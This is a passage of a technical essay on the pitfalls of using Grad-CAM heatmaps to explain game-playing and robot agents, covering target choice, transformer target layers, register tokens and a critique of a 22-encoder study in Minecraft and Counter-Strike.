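Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, encountered the problem of mixed signs with simulated robot arms. Domain randomisation means randomly varying the simulator, in this case mainly its visual appearance, so that the agent copes better with the real world. They made separate Grad-CAM maps for a Fetch arm's movements up and down, left and right, and forward and backward, but found that the maps weren't always clear to interpret. One possible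 reason, they suggest, is that positive and negative contributions were mixed. They preferred occlusion maps, which in their version record only how far the outputs move when a patch is masked, so a patch counts equally whichever way it pushes the arm. They based this preference on how the maps looked, though, and some agents mistook a blurred patch for the object they were meant to reach until the researchers filled the patch from an average image instead.

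Weitkamp and colleagues instead changed the last step of Grad-CAM by replacing ReLU with ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative $x$ into $e^x - 1$, a number between −1 and 0. They cite the "dying ReLU" effect, in which parts of a network get stuck at zero and stop learning. This is an odd reason, because no learning happens through the last step of a heatmap, but ELU does prevent a blank map when every cell is negative.

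Rescaling a map after ELU can light up cells that made no difference to the action. For example, ELU turns signed values of 2, 0 and −3 into 2, 0 and −0.95. If the software then subtracts the minimum and divides by the new maximum, they become 1, 0.32 and 0, so only the cell that counted against the action is dark. This might explain some of the maps that Weitkamp and colleagues list as failures, such as a Pong map in which the whole field is faintly lit except for the ball. They thought such a map might still reflect some pattern the agent used, but a simpler possibility is that the ball counted against the chosen action. ELU can't be the only cause of inverted maps, however, because Rosynski and colleagues kept ReLU and often got them too, especially from poorly trained agents.

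### Targets in robot control

Recent work on robots has to deal with signed outputs all the time, since most commands to an arm are movements along an axis. *DynaFLIP* explains the policy's error instead of its output. For $n$ action outputs, with predictions $\hat{a}_m$ and correct values $a_m$ from a demonstration, the target is the negative mean squared error:

$$y = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}(\hat{a}_m - a_m)^2$$

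A positive gradient now means that a feature would bring the prediction closer to the correct action, whether that lies to the left or the right. The paper reads the maps as showing the regions that most support accurate prediction. But the gradient of $y$ with respect to each output is $-\frac{2}{n}(\hat{a}_m - a_m)$, which depends on the size and direction of the remaining error. In the Counter-Strike frame, suppose the correct turn is −10 and three policies have exactly the same signed map for the turn, −3 at the enemy and 1 at the doorway:

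| Predicted turn | Gradient of $y$ | Enemy | Doorway | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −4 | 12 | −4 | only the enemy |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | blank |
| −12 | 4 | −12 | 4 | only the doorway |

The policy that turns slightly too little appears to rely on the enemy, the one that turns slightly too far appears to rely on the doorway, and the one that turns correctly produces a blank heatmap. This target therefore shows what would reduce the error, which can be quite different from what produced the action. The same problem affects comparisons between encoders, as in *DynaFLIP*, where each frozen encoder has its own trained policy, and each policy has its own errors on a given frame. The target also requires a known correct action, so it can't be used on frames from the agent's own play unless someone labels them.

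*Act to See, See to Act* (2025) explains the action output directly. Its policy pushes a T-shaped block around a table, and Grad-CAM starts from the part of the network that outputs the $x$ and $y$ position of the end-effector, the tip that touches the block. The maps follow the tip along its path. This fits the paper's claim that the policy uses the tip's surroundings, but one would expect roughly the same of any policy that predicts the tip's next position from an image. A map of both coordinates together also has a sign problem. For example, adding $x$ and $y$ into one target would explain movement towards one corner of the table, and a move that raises $x$ and lowers $y$ by the same amount would leave the target unchanged.

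### Averaging over all actions

When an agent has ten outputs and a study has 22 encoders, a separate map for every output soon becomes too much to look at. Schäfer and colleagues averaged over the actions. There are two ways to do this, and they give different pictures because ReLU comes before the averaging in one and after it in the other. Take a Minecraft frame with a tree and a pond, and two buttons:

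| | Tree | Pond |
|---|---|---|
| Signed map for attack | 4 | −1 |
| Signed map for jump | −4 | 3 |
| Average of the two finished maps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Finished map of the average logit | 0 | 1 |

The tree has the largest effect on both buttons, raising one logit and lowering the other. Averaging the two buttons' finished heatmaps leaves the tree as the brightest region. Computing a single heatmap from the average logit makes the tree disappear, because its two effects cancel before the ReLU.

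The average logit is a particularly poor target for a softmax policy. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the average but none of the probabilities, so the average contains no information about which action the agent prefers. In the two-stream network of Rosynski and colleagues, with the standard formula, the average of the Q-values is exactly $V$, so a heatmap of it would explain the part of the Q-values that can't affect the choice of action. For independent buttons, the average logit does reflect a general tendency to press more of them.

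Averaging finished maps loses information too. Suppose the tree contributes 2 to the map of each of ten outputs, while the row of items at the bottom of the screen contributes 5 to the map of one button and 0 to the rest. The averages are 2 and 0.5, so the items appear a quarter as bright as the tree, even though they matter more than anything else for that one button. If the software rescales each map before averaging, the items are only about a tenth as bright as the tree.

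Without that first rescaling, the average depends on the units of each output, and button logits and mouse movements are in different units. Expressing the mouse output in units a hundred times smaller multiplies its gradients by a hundred, so its map dominates the average. One compromise is to rescale each map and take the largest value at each cell instead of the mean. This would keep the items visible, but it would also keep any stray bright spot from an output that hardly responds to the screen.

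### Earlier frames

An action can depend on things that are no longer on the screen. With a recurrent policy such as an LSTM, a common type of network with a memory, the target at time $t$ is a function of the current feature maps $A_t$ and a memory $m_{t-1}$ of earlier frames:

$$y_t = f(A_t, m_{t-1})$$

Grad-CAM on the current frame uses only the gradient with respect to $A_t$ and treats the memory as fixed. If an enemy ducks behind a wall and the agent keeps aiming at the corner, the reason may lie entirely in the memory $m_{t-1}$. The map will then show whatever small influence the wall has, rescaled to full brightness.

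The gradient can be followed further back, through the memory to the feature maps of earlier frames, which gives one map per frame. Rosynski and colleagues did something similar with guided backpropagation for an LSTM agent, going back nine frames. Dai and colleagues found that agents trained with domain randomisation relied more on recurrent processing than agents trained without it, so a map of the current frame alone would leave out more of what drives them. If one of two encoders leads its policy to rely more on memory, its maps will also be less complete.

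Many Atari agents have no memory and receive the last few frames as a stack, which the first convolutional layer blends together. Every feature map then draws on all the frames, so Grad-CAM produces one heatmap for the whole stack. Rosynski and colleagues found this useful in Breakout, where the heatmap showed a trail of the ball's recent positions and so the direction it had come from. But software usually draws the heatmap over the newest frame only, so a bright patch on empty background may mark where the ball was three frames ago. A viewer can't tell from the heatmap whether the agent is responding to the ball's earlier position or to the background itself. An agent that encodes each frame separately, like Malyshau's Quake agent, avoids this problem because each frame can have its own heatmap.

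### Policies without logits

Some game agents have no action output that Grad-CAM can target. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program to play each game and revise it between attempts. The program chose every action from the screen. Over 170 tasks, the best program from up to eight one-minute attempts made 47.80 percent progress on average, compared with 30.90 percent for a single three-minute run by a neural network they had trained to play directly.

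A program might press a key if it finds an obstacle within 40 pixels of the player. Its output is the same at 60 pixels as at 50 and then jumps at 40, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. Grad-CAM can't explain the key press without a usable gradient, but a researcher can read the code, or cover parts of the screen and see whether the key press changes.

Bae, Joo and Kim faced a related obstacle in *Visual Analysis of Feature-based Decision-Making Model with Deep Reinforcement learning*, because their agent learned from numerical features of the game and not from the screen. They recorded rendered frames alongside the agent's actions, trained a convolutional network to imitate the agent from those frames, and applied Grad-CAM to the imitator. The same method would work for a program. In either case, the heatmap explains the imitator, which may have learned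 to predict the right key from something on the screen that the original never used.

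## Getting a map out of different encoder architectures

After the target, the next choice is the target layer, whose features must form a grid to be laid over the screen. pytorch-grad-cam's *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* uses a ResNet's features as they are, but most of its transformer recipes need a function that rearranges the features first. The tutorial also explains that a Grad-CAM map of a remote control shows where the model detects one "in these activations from our target layer", rather than where it detects one in the image. These locations can differ by an amount that depends on the encoder.

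### Encoders that keep a grid

A ResNet keeps its features in a spatial grid through its last block, which is the usual target layer for Grad-CAM. In CLIP ResNet50, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, that block outputs a 7 × 7 grid for a 224 × 224 image.

A FocalNet also ends with a 7 × 7 grid at this picture size. Instead of attention, it uses focal modulation, which multiplies the features at each position by a summary of their surroundings, from close neighbours up to the whole picture. The target layer can be the output of the last block or a normalisation layer inside it. In a block that normalises before modulating, the normalised features feed only the modulation, while a skip connection carries the block's input around it. A map taken at the normalisation layer therefore leaves out whatever reaches the embedding through the skip connection.

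An image autoencoder learns to compress a picture into a short code and rebuild the picture from it. The Stable Diffusion encoder turns a 256 × 256 picture into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell, so its embedding has 4,096 numbers. Grad-CAM would have only four channels to weight if this code were the target layer. A slightly earlier layer has the same grid and hundreds of channels.

### Turning tokens into a grid

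A vision transformer has no grid to begin with. For a 224 × 224 picture and 16-pixel patches, it holds a list of 197 vectors, one class token and 196 patch tokens. The software deletes the class token and lays the others out row by row in a 14 × 14 grid. Counting from zero, patch token $i$ goes to

$$\text{row} = \lfloor i/14 \rfloor, \qquad \text{column} = i \bmod 14$$

so token 100 lands in row 7, column 2. Each position in the vectors then serves as a channel, and the usual Grad-CAM formulas apply.

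Some transformers have more than one extra token, so the MMPretrain toolkit has a setting for how many to remove, described in its guide *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*. A wrong number usually causes an error because the remaining tokens don't fit the grid. Removing the wrong token is worse because it causes no error. If the software drops the last token instead of the first, 196 vectors still remain, but the class token takes the top-left cell and the heat for every patch appears one cell too far to the right.

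The target layer needs more care than in a ResNet. Within a transformer block, tokens exchange information only during the attention operation, and every other step processes each token separately. After the last attention operation, nothing in a patch token can reach the class token any more. If the embedding is the class token's final state, the action logit $y$ doesn't depend on the final patch tokens $x_i$ at all:

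$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = 0 \quad \text{for every patch}$$

All the channel weights are then zero, so the map is blank for every frame and every action. The usual fix is to take features from the normalisation layer just before the last attention operation, as Schäfer and colleagues did. These patch features still feed into the class token, so their gradients aren't zero. The problem doesn't arise for agents like NitroGen, whose policy takes the patch tokens directly as input.

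Not every published description follows this. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) compares convolutional networks with transformers and takes the transformer's features from the last linear layer of the last block. That layer comes after the last attention operation, so the map should be blank if the classifier uses only the class token. Either this classifier also uses the patch tokens, or the description is incomplete.

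Another way to avoid a blank map is to take the channel weights from the class token's gradient instead of averaging the gradient over the patches. At the output of the last block, this produces a map, but it is made from patch features that can no longer affect the model's output. The choice may matter less at earlier layers. *LeGrad* (2024) tried Grad-CAM with and without the class token in the gradient calculation and found that including it helped only marginally.

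A standard transformer has 12 blocks. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six places in each block to take the features from and two ways to weight them, which gives at least 144 possible maps. They drew these maps for one photograph of a terrier. Some marked the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from the middle layers often looked more plausible than those from the last.

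Wall and colleagues also read 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Only 26 justified their version or named its source, while 101 cited only the original method or others designed for convolutional networks. One photograph can't show which version is best, and Wall and colleagues don't claim it does. But two heatmaps labelled "Grad-CAM" may differ because they use different versions of the method, even when both come from the same encoder.

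### Grid size and squashed frames

The architecture determines the size of the grid. A transformer's grid has one cell per patch. The CLIP ResNet50 reduces the image's width and height by a factor of 32, and the Stable Diffusion encoder reduces them by a factor of 8. The last column of the table shows how much of a 640 × 360 Minecraft frame each cell covers.

| Encoder | Picture size | Grid | Frame pixels per cell |
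|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet50 | 224 × 224 | 7 × 7 | 91 × 51 |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 128 × 128 | 8 × 8 | 80 × 45 |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 224 × 224 | 14 × 14 | 46 × 26 |
| DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 224 × 224 | 16 × 16 | 40 × 23 |
| Stable Diffusion autoencoder | 256 × 256 | 32 × 32 | 20 × 11 |

If only one cell is hot, bilinear enlargement turns it into a blob two cells wide and two cells high, because its heat fades to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells. On the Minecraft frame, that blob is about 183 × 103 pixels for CLIP ResNet50 and 40 × 23 for the autoencoder, a 21-fold difference in area. The autoencoder's heatmap therefore seems to highlight one branch and the ResNet's a whole treetop, even if both policies respond to the same branch. Averaging the finer map over blocks of cells until the grids are about the same size removes most of this effect.

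Resizing the frames to a square also distorts them. Minecraft's frames are 16:9, so their width shrinks 1.78 times as much as their height, and a round object becomes a tall oval. Resizing the 280 × 150 Counter-Strike frames to 224 × 224 shrinks their width by a fifth and stretches their height to one and a half times the original, which adds rows of pixels but no detail. A square patch therefore corresponds to a wide rectangle on the player's screen, and the software must stretch the map back before overlaying it on the original frame.

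Squashing may also affect the features. An encoder trained on a game learns from frames with narrowed trees, whereas a frozen encoder was trained on photographs with more natural proportions. Cropping a square from the middle of the frame would avoid the distortion but discard 44 percent of a Minecraft frame's width, and in a shooter the discarded part could include the enemy.

### Negative features

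In the worked example with the trunk and the pond, every feature was zero or positive, so the sign of a channel's weight decided whether the channel added heat. The same rule applies to any layer that ends in ReLU, such as the last block of CLIP ResNet50. It doesn't apply to transformers, because their normalisation layers routinely produce negative values. Features can also be negative in the standard Impala ResNet and the Stable Diffusion encoder, where each block ends by adding its input back in, with no ReLU afterwards.

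Take a channel with weight −0.5. More of this feature lowers the attack logit. At a cell where the feature is −2, the product is

$$-0.5 \times -2 = 1$$

so the cell gets positive heat. One can still make sense of this: the feature counts against attacking and is unusually low here, so the cell looks favourable compared with a cell where the feature is zero. After ReLU, zero normally means that the network didn't detect the feature. In a transformer, zero has no such meaning, and the comparison is arbitrary.

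An arbitrary constant in the encoder's features can change the map without changing the agent's behaviour. A normalisation layer adds a learned constant to each channel, and if the next layer also has a learned constant, it can cancel any change to the first. For two patches with feature values of −2 and 1, the table shows what happens when 3 is added to or subtracted from the channel and the next layer corrects for it.

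| Change to the channel | Features | Multiplied by −0.5 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2, 1 | 1, −0.5 | first patch hot |
| add 3 | 1, 4 | −0.5, −2 | blank |
| subtract 3 | −5, −2 | 2.5, 1 | both hot |

All three agents would press the same buttons. Real maps add up hundreds of channels, so the shifts may partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed. Looking at the signed map before ReLU helps because the shift is the same in every cell, so it doesn't change the differences between cells.

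### Heat in one place, information from another

Even a correct value in the right cell can reflect pixels outside that cell, because each convolution combines neighbouring cells and the area that affects a cell grows with every layer. In the Impala ResNet, which has 15 convolutions of 3 × 3 and three pooling steps, a cell in the last layer can depend on a square 141 pixels wide, which is wider than the 128-pixel image. Pixels near the middle of that square usually have far more influence than those at the edge, so the map still gives a rough location, but a tree can affect cells well outside its outline.

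Attention in a transformer can mix information between any two patches, however far apart they are. Wall and colleagues describe the normalisation layer before attention as coming before the patches mix, which is true only within a block. In a 12-block transformer, the patches have mixed 11 times before the last block. The larger custom transformers in the 22-encoder study have four blocks, so their patches have mixed three times at that point, compared with 23 times in the largest DINOv2. The same target layer is therefore much closer to the input pixels in some encoders than in others.

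A Grad-CAM heatmap that highlights a grey wall in Counter-Strike looks the same whether the agent uses the wall's edge to aim or the wall's token holds information about an enemy elsewhere.

### Register tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that the largest DINOv2 model produces a few patch tokens with very high norms, meaning that their vectors are unusually long. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) sets the cut-off for such tokens at a norm of 150, whereas all the tokens of the older DINO stay below 100. According to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), high-norm tokens make up about 2 percent of DINOv2's patch tokens, which would be roughly five in a 16 × 16 grid.

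The 2023 study tested what these tokens contain by classifying whole photographs from a single patch token. A high-norm token gave much better accuracy than an ordinary one, but had lost much of the detail of its own patch. The researchers concluded that the model reuses the tokens of redundant patches as temporary storage for information about the whole image. To remedy this, they trained the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that serve this purpose and don't belong to any patch.

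This makes a heatmap harder to interpret, because a hot patch of Minecraft sky might be one of these stores. The action logit could depend on that token even if the sky itself had no effect.

It is unclear how much this affects the encoders in the game study, because high-norm tokens don't appear in every size of DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on more models. They confirmed the high-norm tokens in the largest DINOv2, where such patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in areas with little information, but found none in the base-size model. The large model, one size below the largest, had patches that drew a lot of the class token's attention without having high norms. Some small models of other kinds, including a base-size OpenCLIP, also had high-norm tokens. Schäfer and colleagues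 used the small, base and large DINOv2 models but not the largest, so high-norm tokens may be less of a concern for their DINOv2 maps than for their CLIP ones. However, they used OpenAI's CLIP, not OpenCLIP, and the tests used photographs, while game frames contain much larger areas of flat colour.

The target layer also affects whether high-norm tokens can dominate the heatmap. Normalisation brings all the token vectors to a similar length, so no token can dominate by size alone. The pytorch-grad-cam recipe for one large transformer takes the features from just before normalisation, where a token's size can still make it dominate.

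Removing the high-norm tokens no longer requires retraining the encoder. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced them to a small set of neurons and added registers to already trained models, which then performed about as well as models trained with registers. This suits frozen encoders, though one would still have to check that the embedding hadn't changed enough to worsen the policy's performance.

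### Methods built for transformers

Several methods use the transformer's structure instead of treating its tokens as feature maps. The simplest plots the attention weights. Like attention rollout, it gives the same map for every action. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out that a patch can also get a large weight without mattering to the output.

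Gradient-weighted attention deals with both problems by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the target with respect to that weight. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch*, used it on a model that plans moves in small grid worlds. The model sees one picture of a maze, say, and has to choose every move from it, keeping track of its progress in a state token. If $a_p$ is the attention weight from the state token to image patch $p$, and $g_p$ is the gradient of the chosen action's logit with respect to $a_p$, the patch's score is

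$$r(p) = \text{average over layers and heads of } \max(a_p\, g_p,\, 0)$$

Heads are parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer. Attention weights are never negative, so heat on a patch always means that more attention to it would raise the logit. The method keeps a separate gradient for each patch instead of averaging gradients over the picture.

The model found an exact shortest route in 96.3 percent of the test mazes. In the examples shown, the heat followed the planned route through the maze, marking nearby walls and openings. In another task, it marked a printer until the model had picked it up, then the table where the printer belonged. Since the picture never changed, these maps can't simply be marking every object, as some Atari maps seemed to. However, the examples were selected, and both the state and the chosen action change from step to step, so either could explain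 why the heat moves. Mapping one fixed action at every step would separate the two effects. Xiao and colleagues describe the maps only as local sensitivity with the state held fixed.

Relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. In its simplest form, a unit whose inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes two thirds of its relevance to the first and one third to the second. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) found that earlier versions gave nearly the same picture whatever class they were meant to explain. Its own version adds rules for attention and skip connections and produces class-specific maps. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes newer variants that pass relevance through the attention matrix or account for each token's position.

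Some encoders also have a pooling layer that uses attention to combine the patches into one embedding, and its attention weights can be used directly as a heatmap. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, used these heatmaps to compare encoders for robot hands. Their own encoder, CAIP, highlighted the hands and the object they were handling. SigLIP, which was trained on images and captions, often highlighted a few background patches, which the researchers link to the high-norm tokens. DINOv2 has no such pooling layer, so the researchers coloured its patches by similarity. Robots using CAIP succeeded in 76 percent of trials, against 43 percent for the best alternative.

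The maps are poor evidence for explaining the success rates. The DINOv2 picture shows which patches resemble each other, not which patches matter. The researchers also processed the CAIP maps more heavily, cutting off the lower half of the values, which makes any map look more focused. The robot's policy receives the individual patch tokens, so it never uses the pooling layer that the CAIP map depicts.

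When all the encoders are vision transformers, gradient-weighted attention is probably better than Grad-CAM for comparing them, because it avoids the trouble with negative features. It doesn't remove the differences in grid size or the mixing of positions. It also can't cover all 22 encoders in the game study, since the Impala ResNet and the FocalNets have no attention weights. Relevance propagation could in principle cover them all and carry the scores back to the pixels, which would remove the differences in grid size. But focal modulation and the policy's recurrent network would each need their own propagation rules, and two encoders' maps might then differ because of those rules rather than what the encoders learned.

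## The study of 22 encoders in three games

Schäfer and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to all 22 encoders despite these differences in grids and layers. They posted the study in 2023 and revised it in June 2025. Most of it measures how well agents play with each encoder, so the value of the heatmaps depends on what information they add to the scores.

### Encoders, policy and training

The 22 encoders come from 16 architectures. Six of these are fairly small networks (three ResNets and three vision transformers). The researchers trained each of the six end to end twice, once on the original frames and once with image augmentation. Augmentation makes small random changes to each training frame, such as adjusting its colours, rotating it by up to two degrees or shifting it by up to two pixels.

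The other ten are the frozen encoders. Three are versions of CLIP, three are versions of DINOv2, which was pretrained on unlabelled images, and three are FocalNets, which were pretrained to classify photographs. The last is the Stable Diffusion autoencoder.

Every encoder feeds the same kind of policy, with a two-layer LSTM as its memory. The policies differ slightly because the first part has to accept embeddings of different lengths. A single layer that maps the Impala ResNet's 7,200-number embedding to 512 numbers needs about 3.7 million weights, nearly 40 times as many as the encoder has. The researchers suspect that such a large embedding makes the policy harder to learn.

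The three games differ in what the agent sees and what it controls:

| | Minecraft | Counter-Strike | Minecraft Dungeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Chop a tree within a minute | Shoot approaching enemies from a fixed spot | Fight through the "Arch Haven" level |
| Human play to copy | 40 minutes | 45 minutes | 8 hours |
| View | First person | First person | From above at an angle, centred on the player's character |
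| Buttons | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| Mouse or joystick outputs | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Longest run | 1,200 actions | 4,800 actions | 3,000 actions |

The Counter-Strike recordings come from *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (Pearce and Zhu, 2021) and show a player ranked in the top 10 percent. They are from a training mode in which the player stands in the middle of a plain map while unarmed enemies run towards them.

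Each training update used 32 sequences of 100 consecutive frames. Schäfer's team ran 500,000 updates in Minecraft and Counter-Strike and a million in Minecraft Dungeons. This involves a lot of repetition: the Counter-Strike data contain about 45,000 frames, so each frame came up roughly 36,000 times. The researchers trained every agent from three random starting points, called seeds, and averaged the results. (A few runs with the Impala ResNet and ViT Tiny failed, so those averages cover fewer seeds.)

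### How well the agents played

For the end-to-end encoders, the table gives the percentage of Minecraft runs in which the agent chopped a tree and the number of kills per minute in Counter-Strike. "Plain" means without augmentation.

| End-to-end encoder | Minecraft, plain | Minecraft, augmented | Counter-Strike, plain | Counter-Strike, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impala ResNet | 4.00 | 14.00 | 6.78 | 11.73 |
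| ResNet 128 | 12.67 | 10.00 | 0.38 | 17.40 |
| ResNet 256 | 10.00 | 6.67 | 1.18 | 11.40 |
| ViT Tiny | 23.33 | 20.00 | 0.09 | 6.67 |
| ViT 128 | 19.00 | 20.33 | 2.56 | 7.29 |
| ViT 256 | 24.33 | 13.67 | 0.24 | 5.36 |

The frozen encoders are much larger, but their scores don't simply rise with size:

| Frozen encoder | Weights, in millions | Minecraft | Counter-Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet50 | 38 | 19.33 | 5.56 |
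| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 86 | 11.33 | 6.02 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 303 | 11.33 | 2.87 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 21 | 22.33 | 3.53 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 86 | 25.33 | 2.98 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 303 | 32.00 | 5.45 |
| FocalNet Large | 205 | 16.00 | 1.93 |
| FocalNet XLarge | 364 | 15.33 | 2.44 |
| FocalNet Huge | 683 | 13.00 | 1.36 |
| Stable Diffusion autoencoder | 34 | 20.00 | 0.87 |

In Minecraft, the largest DINOv2 in the study scored highest, at 32.00 percent, compared with 24.33 percent for the best end-to-end encoder, ViT 256. Even the top score is modest, given that OpenAI's VPT agents, which learned from far more Minecraft play, scored between 25 and 55 percent.

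The order reversed in Counter-Strike, where the augmented ResNet 128 made 17.40 kills per minute and the best frozen encoder, CLIP ViT-B/16, made 6.02. ViT 256, the best end-to-end encoder in Minecraft, made 0.24 without augmentation. A person who doesn't play games made 14.32, and a casual player made 26.21.

In Minecraft Dungeons, the researchers recorded how many runs reached each of six zones: the beach, gate, path, stairs, books and cave. DINOv2 ViT-B/14 did best of all 22 encoders. The larger ViT-L/14 may have been held back by its slower speed, because this game can't be paused while the agent computes. It took 7.93 actions per second, compared with 9.81 for ViT-B/14, and the policies had learned from data with ten per second. The researchers saw no sign in the agents' behaviour that the slower ones were badly hampered, but they didn't test this separately, and a heatmap of a still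 frame can't show a delay.

A score also depends on how much the policy has learned. The researchers retrained four of the Minecraft agents on a tenth of the data, 14 recordings totaling about three and a half minutes. With DINOv2 ViT-L/14, the success rate fell from 32.00 to 15.00 percent, slightly below the 16.50 percent of ViT Tiny trained on the same tenth. The DINOv2 encoder was frozen, so the loss must have come from the policy. The study doesn't compare heatmaps from the two DINOv2 agents on the same frames, which would have shown how much a map can change when only the policy does.

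### How the researchers made the maps

The researchers used the pytorch-grad-cam library. They took all the policy's actions as targets and averaged the maps, so each encoder has one heatmap per frame. The target layer depended on the architecture:

| Encoder | Target layer |
|---|---|
| ResNets | The last ResNet block |
| Vision transformers | The normalisation layer before the last attention operation |
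| FocalNets | The normalisation layer before the last focal modulation |
| Stable Diffusion autoencoder | The last ResNet block in the middle part of the encoder |

The library's PyPI page suggests the same layers for ResNets and vision transformers but none for FocalNets or this autoencoder, so the researchers had to extend the pattern to those models.

The study includes maps for a few frames from each game, always using the agent from seed 0. Another seed would have changed only the policy for a frozen encoder, but both the encoder and the policy for one trained end to end. Some encoders' scores varied a great deal between seeds. The three agents with the augmented Impala ResNet averaged 11.73 kills per minute in Counter-Strike with a standard deviation of 8.42, and the map shows only one of them. Maps from the other two seeds would have made the encoders easier to compare, because a difference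 between two encoders means little if two seeds of the same encoder differ as much.

Averaging over actions also has a different effect in each game. Mouse or joystick movements make up two of the ten outputs in Minecraft and four of the 15 in Minecraft Dungeons, but two of the three in Counter-Strike. If left and up are the negative directions, as is usual for screen coordinates, ReLU removes an enemy to the upper left from both mouse maps, so only the trigger map can show it. An enemy to the lower right can appear in all three. If the researchers counted the mouse among "all actions", an enemy's brightness on the averaged map depends partly on which side of the crosshair it is on. If they used only the trigger, the map shows nothing about aiming.

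The study also doesn't specify whether the researchers ran the preceding frames through the agent first or started with the policy's memory empty. Training reset that memory at the start of every 100-frame sequence, so an empty memory wouldn't be entirely new to the policy, but heatmaps made from one would describe an agent that has only just begun to play.

### What they saw in Minecraft and Minecraft Dungeons

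The researchers judged the maps by eye. They didn't score the maps or alter any frame to see whether the agent's output changed. The library includes tools for this kind of check, but the study reports no results from them. One of these tools, Remove and Debias, removes the pixels a map ranks highest and measures the effect on the output.

In Minecraft, most encoders' maps highlighted nearby terrain, wood and signs of chopping progress. This fits the task, but terrain and wood fill much of the screen when an agent stands in a forest, so a randomly placed blob would often land on them. Interpreting the pattern would require knowing how much of each frame the highlighted features cover.

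If most encoders share this pattern, it also can't explain why success rates in Minecraft range from 4 to 32 percent. The better encoders' maps may mark the trunk more precisely, or more consistently from frame to frame, but the researchers don't report such a difference.

The signs of chopping are more interesting because a policy could use them as a cue to keep attacking. When a player hits a block in Minecraft, cracks spread across it, and an agent that stops too early has to start again. However, the block under attack is always at the crosshair in the middle of the screen, so a policy that responds to whatever is there could produce the same heat. The policy's memory may also keep the attack going without the cracks.

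In Minecraft Dungeons, many maps highlighted the player's character and enemies. Enemies appear in varying places, so heat that follows them from frame to frame would be decent evidence that the action outputs are sensitive to them. Heat on the character is weaker evidence. The camera keeps the character at the centre of every frame, so its position carries no information about what to do next, although its pose or the direction it faces might.

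Some of the heat fell on neither. The researchers guess that these spots might be way points that the agent uses to navigate. This is plausible, since an agent that copies a route through a fixed level could well learn to turn left at a particular rock. But almost any spot of heat on the scenery could count as a way point after the fact. A better test could use the boundaries of the six zones and the plot of where the human players went, both of which are in the study. If the spots were way points, they should tend to lie where the route bends or passes a landmark, and reappear whenever the agent comes through the same place.

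From all three games, the researchers conclude that both end-to-end and pre-trained encoders capture relevant information. They also warn that the maps "vary greatly between images and visual encoders", which makes general conclusions difficult. Their conclusion about the encoders is probably right, but the scores support it better than the maps do. In Counter-Strike, an agent could hardly make five or six kills a minute without some information about where the enemies are, and the frame is its only source. For particular frames, the maps suggest which parts the outputs are sensitive to.

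### The unclear Counter-Strike maps

In Counter-Strike, many heatmaps highlighted the areas around enemies and the edges of obstacles that enemies might be hiding behind. This could be a sign of anticipation, since skilled players watch those edges too. But the edges are also among the few things that stand out on a plain grey game map, and convolutional features often respond to edges whatever the task. The evidence for anticipation would be stronger if the heatmaps showed more heat on edges where enemies do appear than on equally sharp edges where they never do.

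For most of the pre-trained encoders, the researchers found these patterns less clear. These encoders also scored far below the best end-to-end ones, and the two findings may be related. The researchers suggest that the scores may be low because there is little contrast between enemies and background, so the frozen encoders' embeddings may lack important information. If an encoder had no feature that distinguished a grey figure from a grey wall, Grad-CAM couldn't highlight the figure and the policy couldn't aim at it.

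The maps can't confirm this because they depend on the policy as well as the encoder. A policy that aims badly could produce a scattered map even from a good embedding. In the deep transformers, the mixing of patches could also make a map look unclear even if the policy aims well.

It is also not obvious that clear maps go with good play. Without augmentation, agents using five of the six end-to-end encoders made between 0.09 and 2.56 kills per minute, fewer than agents using any of the three best frozen encoders. If those five encoders had clear maps, an agent can have a clear map and still make few kills. If their maps were unclear, then unclear maps aren't limited to frozen encoders. The researchers single out the pre-trained encoders but don't compare the maps' clarity with the scores.

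Augmentation is a strong alternative explanation for the scores. Averaged across the Counter-Strike columns, the plain end-to-end encoders got 1.9 kills per minute, the frozen ones 3.3 and the augmented ones 10.0. The frozen encoders, which were used without augmentation, therefore trail only the augmented ones. In Minecraft, augmentation made little difference on average (15.6 percent without it and 14.1 percent with it), and the best frozen encoder came first.

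The researchers did not use augmentation with the frozen encoders because they worked from stored embeddings, which cut the time for 2,500 training steps with DINOv2 ViT-L/14 from about 280 minutes to under five. At the slower rate, 500,000 steps would take 39 days on the same machine. But without augmentation, the policy received exactly the same embedding for a Counter-Strike frame each of the roughly 36,000 times it came up, which makes it easy to memorise the recordings instead of learning to aim. With little extra computation, the researchers could have stored embeddings for, say, 20 altered copies of each frame to test whether this was the problem.

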